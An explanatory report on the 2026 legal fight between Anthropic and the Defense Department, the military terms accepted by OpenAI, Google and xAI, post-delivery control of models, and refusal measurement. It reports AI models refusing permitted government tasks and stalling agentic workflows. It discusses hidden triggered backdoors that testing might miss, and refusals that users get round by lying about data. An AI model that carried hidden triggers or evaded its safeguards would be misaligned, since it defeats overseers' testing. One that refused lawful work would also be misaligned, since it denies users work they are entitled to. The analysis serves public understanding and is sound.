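Besides raising concerns about reliability, Anthropic argued that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The department was therefore right to see a moral stance as well as a technical warning, though a company can sincerely hold both.

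At the May hearing, two appeals judges treated the unreliability of language models as a reason to exclude Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude might not work as the government wants, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every language model has this problem. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors, and the department then replaced it with other language models. Unpredictability is a better argument for keeping any language model away from autonomous weapons than for excluding only Claude.

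Anthropic argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An agency with records on millions of people once had to pay staff to read them, which limited what it could do. A model removes much of that cost. It could combine location data, purchases and social media posts, all lawfully obtained, into a profile of each adult in a city. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is again a problem of reliability.

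One can argue that Congress should close any gaps in surveillance law, and that a company should not do so by contract. That objection would be fair if Anthropic claimed to make rules for the country, but its ban bound only customers who used Claude, and Congress could still pass any law it wanted. A more practical weakness is that an agency can do the same analysis with another company's model, so the ban kept Anthropic out of such work but did little to protect Americans from it.

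The D.C. Circuit lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and only Thayer's supporting the department. The company's backers included former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers, Catholic moral theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and employees of OpenAI and Google.

Not all of these briefs depend on agreeing with Anthropic's two limits. In a brief written by the law firm Gibson Dunn, 149 former judges argued that national security creates no exception to ordinary judicial review (Gibson Dunn, 2026). Someone could accept that argument and still think Anthropic should have agreed to the clause. Trade associations were worried about their members, who had built Claude into products for the government and did not know which rules applied to them.

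### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth used two statutes to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. One is section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives him a similar power but defines the risk more broadly. A company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to take its case to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

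| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The list also includes "manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| What the court reviewed | The designation, President Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | The exclusion from the department's supply chain |
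| Result | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the department, September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

In court, the government described the section 3252 designation as much narrower than the ban Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists the Justice Department's assurances that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Defense Department. The designation would not even stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for one of the Defense Department's national security systems, though the department could forbid this separately.

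### The ruling for Anthropic

District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled on the whole case on August 27. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as sabotage and hacking. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or by "stubbornly" insisting on contract terms.

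Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss any. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

The official reasons looked like a pretext to Lin. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation, and two days later he sent an email about being "very close" to a deal. Lin thought it unlikely that an official who truly feared sabotage by Anthropic would keep trying to sign a contract with the company.

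Lin also ruled for Anthropic on two constitutional claims. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Hegseth had denounced its "arrogance" in his post, and Michael had listed its hostility "through the press" among the reasons for the designation in his memorandum. She held that the Fifth Amendment required the government to notify Anthropic and let it respond before acting. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin said the department could still stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

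### The ruling for the department

The D.C. Circuit had leaned toward the department from the start, refusing in April to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against courts managing military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

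Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny, they reasoned that "any person" in the 2018 act can include a friendly American supplier, and that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the department will need new versions because it cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". A company that rejects some lawful military uses might therefore train a future Claude in a way that denies them to the department, and the judges accepted this as a risk the act covers. They also let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude to find a milder solution.

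This reading is very broad, because every AI company decides in training what its model will refuse and so "manipulates" its product in the court's sense. The defense secretary must still find a significant risk to national security before he excludes a company, but the judges left him wide discretion in deciding whether one exists.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, criticized the decision in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for adding to contractors' uncertainty. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats.

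Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion and deceit. She wrote that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

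A Clearinghouse summary of the D.C. Circuit case has Henderson arguing the opposite, that Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly an error, perhaps a missing "not". The passages Bot Mutiny quotes from her dissent make sense only if she thought the company fell outside the definition, and she had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. On the question of notice, the majority accepted that the department needed to act quickly and could hear from Anthropic afterward. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the full determination on March 19, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it. The company then asked him to reconsider,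 and he refused on June 3.

### Why the courts disagreed

The courts disagreed mostly because the statutes differ. An honest American company can be "any person" and "manipulate" a product without being "an adversary" or trying to "subvert" a system. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, and both courts could be right about the statute each was applying.

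The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. In his statement of February 26, Amodei both rejected the contract term and criticized the government's position, so the timing of the measures does not show which provoked them. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier, which suggests that the refusal mattered more. But the dispute was already in the newspapers by then, and Michael complained about the publicity in his memorandum.

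The government's position became less consistent in California, where it told Lin that it feared Anthropic would secretly alter Claude regardless of the department's contractual rights. She took this to mean that signing the clause would not have protected the company, which is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's view that the company was excluded because it refused to sign. The two courts were also judging different acts. Trump and Hegseth could have published their posts to punish Anthropic's speech even if the department had a separate, lawful reason for the exclusion.

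On the question of notice, Lin relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's own August 18 decision in a case brought by the company Hesai. The court held that the government must normally warn a business before labeling it a "Chinese military company", unless it can show a specific need for speed. Five weeks later, the panel in Anthropic's case found the situation urgent enough to justify giving no warning. That finding is open to question because the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

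Politics is at best a partial explanation. President Biden appointed Lin, and President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

### The state of the cases

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and federal appeals courts rarely grant such requests. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

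The government had appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit rules. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August ruling.

For now, civilian agencies may buy Claude again and defense contractors may do business with Anthropic, but neither the department nor its contractors may build Claude into the department's information systems. A win on rehearing would lift the exclusion but would not restore Anthropic's contract. Neither court ruled that the "any lawful use" requirement was illegal, so the department could still insist on the clause and buy from companies that accept it.

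## What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed about refusals and limits

In 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to let the Defense Department use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI has published part of its terms, a leak to the press revealed some of Google's, and xAI's are almost entirely secret. OpenAI's and Google's terms appear to differ most on who controls the safeguards around the model.

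### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The disputed OpenAI paper that The Intercept obtained is labeled version P00003 of the company's 2025 agreement. It required OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

The Intercept found no description of the requests that these models should stop refusing. The quoted definition also includes no maximum refusal rate or test for judging compliance, although the redacted parts of the document could contain both. A refusal rate is the share of tested prompts that a model refuses, so it depends heavily on which prompts the testers choose. The same model might refuse 1% of questions about supply records and half of all questions about air strikes. Under the quoted wording, the department could perhaps have rejected a model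 that refused often, but the two sides would have had to argue about what "minimal" meant.

OpenAI denies that the wording ever took effect. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the department proposed it, OpenAI rejected it and the department then removed it. Both sides signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which shows that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003. This is consistent with Evans's account if the released text is an earlier draft of the signed version.

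The department's denial was narrower. Its spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. That could be true even if the February 6 version contained the phrase, because the parties amended the agreement again three weeks later. Still, the government's lawyer eventually withdrew his confirmation and said the document was not final. The phrase was most likely a request that OpenAI turned down, but confirming that would require the signed text.

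According to OpenAI, the department wanted a model that rarely refuses. The February 27 amendment still has the heading about Mission Models, with everything under it redacted, so OpenAI apparently still had to test and refine them. The company could train such a model to decline fewer military requests even if the contract didn't require it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". She may be right, but the definition covers only the model, so OpenAI could train it to answer nearly everything and still run separate software that blocks some of the answers.

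### The limits in OpenAI's classified agreement

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks on February 27 and defended it the next day in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company listed three "red lines", or uses it would not allow:

- mass domestic surveillance
- directing autonomous weapons systems
- high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens

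The contract language that OpenAI published with this list first lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic had refused to accept the same permission without its two bans. The clauses that follow restrict this use mostly by citing rules that already bind the department.

**Autonomous weapons.** The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause is much weaker than the red line. Suppose the department wants a model to direct guns that shoot down incoming drones, and its policy does not require a person to approve each shot. The red line would forbid this, but the clause would not. The department's directive on autonomous weapons does not rule out such a policy.

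OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). A commander can be responsible for a weapon that chose its own target, so human responsibility does not guarantee human control.

The published clause on high-stakes decisions covers only those that already require a human's approval under the same laws and policies. It does not list these decisions.

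The surveillance terms in the original text added little to what the law already required. They barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing surveillance law. They also ruled out use for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws permit it.

After criticism from the public and its own employees, OpenAI announced stronger terms on March 2. The system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban on deliberate tracking covers personal data the government buys. This seems to restrict the department more than the law does, since the law allows such purchases. OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

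The new terms leave a gap for surveillance that is not deliberate. Lawyers and employees told the Financial Times that the government might still monitor Americans "incidentally", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The ban applies if an analyst uses a model to follow one American's movements through purchased phone records. It is less clear whether it applies if she searches a whole city's records for a foreign agent and the model maps thousands of Americans' contacts in the process.

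Anthropic had tried to close this gap. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that near the end of the negotiations the department offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused. OpenAI's amendment names purchased data, but it forbids deliberate surveillance, not bulk analysis itself. The department may therefore have been able to accept the amendment without giving up what it had wanted from Anthropic.

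OpenAI also says that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so that later changes to those rules cannot loosen the limits. The only rule with a full date in the published text is the weapons directive of January 25, 2023, which appears in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control mentions only "Department policy". The excerpt doesn't establish OpenAI's claim, though the unpublished parts of the contract may support it more fully.

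### The safety stack

OpenAI relies heavily on what it calls its "safety stack". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, explains the term as a layered system of technical, policy and human controls between a model and its use in the real world. OpenAI describes these parts:

- The models keep their safety training. OpenAI says it is not supplying "guardrails off" models.
- OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers.
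- The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices", a category that can include drones and aircraft.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

Altman was more direct about refusals at a staff meeting on February 27, a few hours before he announced the deal. According to Goldman, he told employees that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. The published contract language includes neither that promise nor the "full discretion" over the safety stack that OpenAI mentions in its own description of the deal. Both may be in the unpublished parts.

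Even if the government kept this promise, the models might refuse very few requests. OpenAI could still choose to loosen their restrictions, and a model with safety training can still answer most military questions. The company said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, but did not say which safeguards were key.

The cloud-only rule gives less protection against autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, but a drone could carry simple flight software and receive its targets by radio from a model in a data center. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher says current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. The rule therefore mainly prohibits something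 that was already impractical, though it could matter more as smaller models improve.

### Amodei's charge of "safety theater"

Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Amodei wrote a memo to Anthropic's staff, which The Information later published. He estimated that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. The percentages are a guess, but he gave technical reasons, which The Decoder summarizes:

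- A model does not know whether a person will review its answer before anyone acts on it.
- It cannot tell whether the data it is analyzing comes from Americans or foreigners, or how the government obtained the data.
- Its refusals are unreliable, and users can often get around them by lying about the data.

These objections apply to classifiers as well as to models, since a classifier given only a table of phone records can classify it only by the table's label. The safeguards should work better when the text itself shows the danger, as in a request for malware.

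Amodei also criticized Palantir, the contractor through which agencies used Claude. He wrote that it had offered both companies a classifier to block certain uses and had treated their concerns as a need to placate unhappy employees. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans said that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on Defense Department business, so this criticism does not apply to OpenAI's safety stack.

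OpenAI had argued almost the opposite in a defense of the deal published before the memo leaked. It said that other companies had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, and that its own agreement had more protections than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The comparison is fair for real-time safeguards, because the software on Claude Gov can only record risk scores, and OpenAI's classifiers do more if they work as described. OpenAI's cleared staff might also learn facts about a project that the model doesn't have access to, which partly answers Amodei's objection.

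OpenAI expressed more confidence than its unfinished agreement justified. It wrote that it was "confident that this cannot happen", referring to both autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Days later its national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said that the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The two sides had set aside three months to work out technical protections and specific uses. Altman said the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

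Amodei had reason to attack a competitor that had just taken over his company's business, and he called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He apologized after the memo leaked (Fortune, 2026). His technical argument is still sound for uses that depend on a hidden purpose. It also makes the contract's wording very important, and OpenAI's published wording on autonomous weapons is weaker than the ban Anthropic defended.

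### Google's terms

Google signed its agreement for classified work on April 27, 2026, and a spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its contract with the department, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The known terms come from a report by The Information, which cited an unnamed source. Reuters could not verify the report, but another source confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios.

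Google's agreement reportedly permits "any lawful government purpose". Its main limit, quoted in a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, is that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". This clause specifically includes target selection, which OpenAI's published language does not mention. Another clause denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

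Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the limit has no legal force. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, he reads "should not be used for" to mean that such uses would be unwelcome, not as a promise that the department could break. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between identifying a target and firing at it. If both are right, Google's clause names target selection but would not stop the department from automating it.

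Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Bullock told Nolan that if a technical safeguard prevents a lawful use, Google has to remove it. OpenAI, by contrast, says it may leave a filter in place even if the filter blocks a lawful request.

The reported duty concerns settings and filters, and it is unclear whether Google would also have to retrain Gemini if the model itself refused. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Google said it was providing its "commercial models" through an API, a connection that lets other software send prompts to a model. This suggests that it had no plans for a special military model. Users may therefore get Gemini's ordinary refusals, with looser filters around the model.

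Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence told Nolan that, on the available evidence, the deal looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Bullock agreed that Google's terms were looser but cautioned that OpenAI had released only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

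Google made a broader pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage for the military. It promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but dropped that pledge in February 2025. Biddle notes that OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms in 2024. OpenAI and its competitors still forbid the public to use their models for some dangerous purposes, such as developing weapons of mass destruction.

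Google still observes some limits in practice. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. However, the withdrawal does not restrict what customers do with Gemini.

### xAI's terms

xAI accepted the department's standard earlier than the other two and, as far as anyone outside knows, without conditions. In mid-February an administration official said that one company was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level". A source identified it as xAI in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A defense official confirmed a signed agreement for classified systems a few days later, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI did not respond to either request for comment.

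xAI has not announced any red lines for the deal and the contract language is not public, so the agreement could contain undisclosed limits. The company's other choices suggest that it worries less than its competitors about military uses. It bid in a department contest for autonomous drone software, while OpenAI limited its part to turning voice commands into digital instructions and stayed out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has mocked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approaches to safety.

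Even less is known about which requests Grok's government edition refuses. The Blaze quotes a promise that xAI would supply "government-optimized foundation models" for GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. "Optimized" could mean that the models are trained to refuse less, but it could equally mean that they handle government documents better.

### Reports of lifted safeguards

Axios reported in February that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all "lifted their ordinary safeguards" for the military's unclassified systems. If accurate, this is the broadest public statement about how the three companies loosened their products. But Axios did not say whether the companies had changed the models' training, the filters or the usage rules. ChatGPT and Grok did not reach GenAI.mil until August 31, so for those two the report may describe what the companies had agreed to rather than what staff were using.

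It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement nine days later that it would not remove key safeguards. The company might have relaxed less important ones, or accepted looser terms for unclassified work, where the stakes are lower. One source told Axios that the lawful-use standard hardly matters there because staff mostly want help with things like PowerPoint slides.

### The May agreements

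The department's May 2026 agreements with eight companies permit "lawful operational use". It is unclear whether these agreements replaced the terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted earlier that year or added to them.

In a July 6 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's contract language had changed since February, and whether the department had offered any of the companies terms it had not offered Anthropic. She wrote that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard. OpenAI had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. Google's reported terms are different, so either the department did not do so or Google accepted less favorable terms.

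OpenAI said in September that its signed agreement still contained the three red lines and that its tools refuse uses that cross them. That is the company's most recent public statement about refusals, and it has not released the current contract or any refusal rates to support it.

### The four companies compared

The table shows what is known about each company's terms and products for national security work. The Anthropic row describes Claude Gov before the department excluded the company. Its entries on safeguards and usage policy come from facts that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found undisputed. "Documented" means a court finding or published contract text supports the entry, "claimed" means the entry depends on the company's word, and "reported" means the contract terms are known only through the press.

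| Company | Training | Safeguards | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trained to refuse less (claimed); refusal rate unknown | Record risk scores but cannot block (documented) | Bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (documented) |
| OpenAI | Keeps safety training (claimed); refusal rate unknown | OpenAI controls and updates them (claimed) | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions (documented in excerpts) |
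| Google | Commercial models (claimed); refusal rate unknown | Google must help adjust them on request (reported) | Any lawful government purpose, with a probably unenforceable statement on surveillance and weapons (reported) |
| xAI | "Government-optimized" models promised (claimed); effect on refusals unknown | Unknown on classified networks | All lawful use (reported); any further limits unknown |

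## Who can test, watch and change a model after delivery

After Anthropic delivers a Claude model for classified use, the Defense Department and its contractors control almost everything about it. They test the model and decide when to put it into service, and they alone can see what it does. Anthropic regains influence only when the department wants a newer Claude, which only Anthropic can train. The department's technical case against the company did not distinguish between a model already delivered and a newer one.

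### From delivery to replacement

Most of what the public knows about the process comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, in the case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He had an interest in showing that the company has little power. But the government's record contained nothing on the subject, and its lawyers relied on his description of the testing where it supported their argument. They offered no evidence against his account of Anthropic's access.

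Cloud providers and the department test each new model with prompts that imitate real work, which is a good way to find ordinary errors and refusals. If a model refuses none of 1,000 randomly chosen, realistic prompts, the testers can be about 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than 3 in 1,000 prompts of that kind. They learn little from this result about prompts unlike the ones they tried.

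An approved model is static and does not learn from its users, but the software around it can change. A contractor might rewrite the instructions that go with every prompt or connect a new database, and users would then get different answers from the same model. Anthropic has no part in such changes unless the contractor asks for help.

A static model also keeps its flaws. Suppose Anthropic discovers that a certain phrasing causes Claude to give dangerous answers. The company can add a filter for that phrasing to its commercial service, but if the copy is on a classified network, it can only warn the department and offer a replacement.

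### Enforcing a limit without access

On a classified network, the developer has to trust the customer to follow usage limits. If a military unit broke the ban on mass surveillance, the evidence would stay on that network, and the people who had seen it would generally be forbidden to discuss it with outsiders.

The company can ask questions. In the only known case, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about an operation abroad, and Under Secretary Emil Michael later listed the question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. He wrote, perhaps correctly, that the contractor's terms "clearly permitted" the use, but he did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model has few other ways to find out whether a customer is keeping a promise, and Michael's response gives other suppliers a reason not to ask.

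With proof of a breach, Anthropic could sue or refuse to supply the next version, but it could not switch off the copy already in use on the department's network.

### The claims in Michael's memorandum

Michael's four-page memorandum of March 2, 2026 contained the government's entire rationale for the measures against Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during combat operations. He also feared "drift", and described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. A backdoor is a concealed way to control a system or trigger unwanted behavior. According to Bot Mutiny, Michael also cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". (Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers.)

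The court record contradicts the first fear for deployed models. Anthropic cannot change Claude in the middle of an operation because it has no way to reach the copy on the classified network. The government's record did not describe, even in general terms, how the company could do it. The department mentioned an audit of its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim in court that the audit had found any wrongdoing. By the August ruling, the government had largely abandoned the argument that Anthropic had backdoor access.

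Michael was also wrong about drift in a deployed model. He wrote that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic, but the company cannot introduce data into a model it has handed over. Engineers usually use "drift" to mean a loss of accuracy that occurs because the world changes while the model stays the same. For example, a model trained before an enemy fields a new missile launcher may mistake the launcher for a truck. Claude could drift in this sense, and the remedy is a newer model, so the problem is that the military depends on its supplier rather than that the supplier might interfere.

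Hidden behavior is a harder concern to dismiss, because it requires no access after delivery. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then give subtly wrong answers. The static copy would carry this flaw onto the classified network, and testers would probably miss it unless their prompts contained the phrase. Anthropic presented evidence that existing tests would find vulnerabilities it had introduced. That conclusion seems too strong, since no set of test prompts can cover everything a user might type.

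The department, however, gave the district court no evidence that its tests were inadequate and did not explain why they would miss hidden biases. The argument also applies to every supplier. Judge Rita Lin observed that many companies that sell information technology to the military could slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. After the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than its competitors, its only objection specific to Anthropic was "trust".

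Its evidence for distrust was mainly the company's public criticism and the executive's question to the contractor, neither of which makes sabotage likely. Lin found no reason to suspect sabotage, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said at the appeals court's hearing in May that she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios.

The Defense Department would need to test Claude even if it trusted Anthropic completely, because an honest company can deliver a model with a fault it doesn't know about. Language models can behave in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

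### The appeals court and the next model

The D.C. Circuit majority based its decision partly on future models. According to Bot Mutiny, when Anthropic said it has no "kill switch" for Claude, the judges pointed out that the company trains each new version. On this view, it does not matter whether Anthropic can reach a deployed copy.

The judges had some evidence that training can obstruct the government's use of a model. They noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The best-known case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial Claude, so it is weak evidence about a model trained for the military.

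Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles, which makes the model's behavior harder for a customer to predict. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the court that these principles include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. A tester can easily check whether Claude refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but would find it much harder to foresee every situation in which Claude might weigh someone's privacy against an officer's request. It is unclear how far the same principles shape Claude Gov.

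Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, Reuters reported. A refusal affects one request, which the user can often rephrase, and does not shut the model down. The danger is greater in an agentic workflow, where one refusal can stop every later step. A program that expects a list of fuel depots and receives a refusal may fail, perhaps with nobody monitoring it.

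Testing is better suited to this risk than to hidden behavior. Before approving a new Claude model, the department can run a planned workflow thousands of times and count how often refusals interrupt it. If the rate is too high, the department can keep the old model while it looks for another supplier. Lin relied on the department's control over when new models enter service in finding that concerns about them were not urgent.

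The majority would answer that an old model gradually becomes a handicap. That is a fair point, and it was stronger in March 2026, when the military depended heavily on Claude for classified work, than in September, when it had several suppliers.

### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI says its own classifiers and cleared staff let it keep some of the control that Anthropic gave up. The table compares the two arrangements, but its entries for OpenAI are based largely on the company's own description.

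| Action | Claude Gov | OpenAI's models on classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Test a new model | Cloud providers and the department | Procedure not public |
| See prompts and answers | The department and possibly its contractors, but not Anthropic | OpenAI's classifiers process them; staff access not public |
| Change the filters | The department or a contractor, if either runs any | OpenAI |
| Train a replacement | Anthropic | OpenAI |
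| Stop a particular answer | Anthropic cannot; a contractor's filter might | OpenAI's classifiers, if they work as described |

Anthropic's arrangement gives the department more certainty, because the model it uses is the one it tested and Anthropic cannot read its secrets. But to correct a fault, the department has to wait for a whole new model, and Anthropic cannot notice misuse or intervene.

OpenAI can respond much faster if its engineers learn of a new way to trick the model, because they can update a classifier without retraining the model. But an update can block requests that worked the day before, so the department's earlier test results may no longer hold. The department also has to let a private company's software, and perhaps its staff, close to classified work.

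Michael's fear of a supplier that can "alter system guardrails" therefore fits OpenAI's arrangement better than Anthropic's. The department accepted OpenAI's arrangement four days before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The department may have the right to approve every change to the classifiers, which would reduce the danger, but OpenAI has not published such a term. The department seems to have cared less about a supplier's technical access than about whether the supplier would accept all lawful uses.

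OpenAI's staff may also be a weaker check than the company implies. An engineer who sees a troubling use on a classified network cannot freely describe it to colleagues who lack clearances or to the public. A few employees could therefore know about a breach while the executives who could act on it do not.

### Published safety tests and outside checks

Anthropic says it gave Claude Gov its usual safety testing, but no public evidence shows that the four companies' published safety tests or risk reports cover the government editions. The district court described the Defense Department's own tests but gave no results.

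A published test of a public model still gives some indication of how the government edition will behave, depending on what the company changed. If the edition is the ordinary model on a secure server, the model's tendencies should be the same. Results that depended on the public service's filters may not carry over, especially for Google, which reportedly has to adjust its filters at the government's request. For Claude Gov, the public results are least useful on refusals, because Anthropic trained the model to refuse less.

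A company may conclude in a risk report that a model is safe enough to release partly because its staff can detect misuse and close the accounts responsible. That reasoning fails when the model runs on a network the company cannot see. A risk report on the public Claude could therefore be accurate but of little use for judging the danger of the same model in classified use.

Few people outside the department could check. The cloud providers and contractors that handle the models have access, but they earn money from the deployments and cannot publish classified findings. The judges in Anthropic's two cases relied on documents and arguments and did not test Claude. Congress could demand classified briefings, but Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July 2026 that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the newer contracts. The Government Accountability Office can examine company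 records under many prototype agreements, but those records might not show how a model behaves.

Independent researchers cannot log in to Claude Gov. But Anthropic presumably keeps a copy of each model it trains, so it could let outsiders test one without access to a classified network, unless a contract or secret training material prevents this. Such a test could measure how often the model refuses military requests, but it would not reveal which instructions contractors add to the prompts or what the military asks.

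## What has been measured about refusals

Researchers have measured how often public models refuse military requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish some refusal figures for their public models. No company or agency appears to have published a refusal rate for a government edition. The existing figures are easy to misread because they depend on which prompts the testers choose and which answers they count as refusals.

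### How testers count refusals

A tester sends a model a set of prompts and sorts the answers, usually with software because there can be thousands. The simplest software looks for phrases such as "I can't". This works well for older models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so a fixed list of phrases probably misses more of their refusals.

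A phrase search can also miss evasive answers. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that responded to politically sensitive prompts by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating the state's position. The researchers instead had a second language model judge the answers and gave it twelve categories of refusal.

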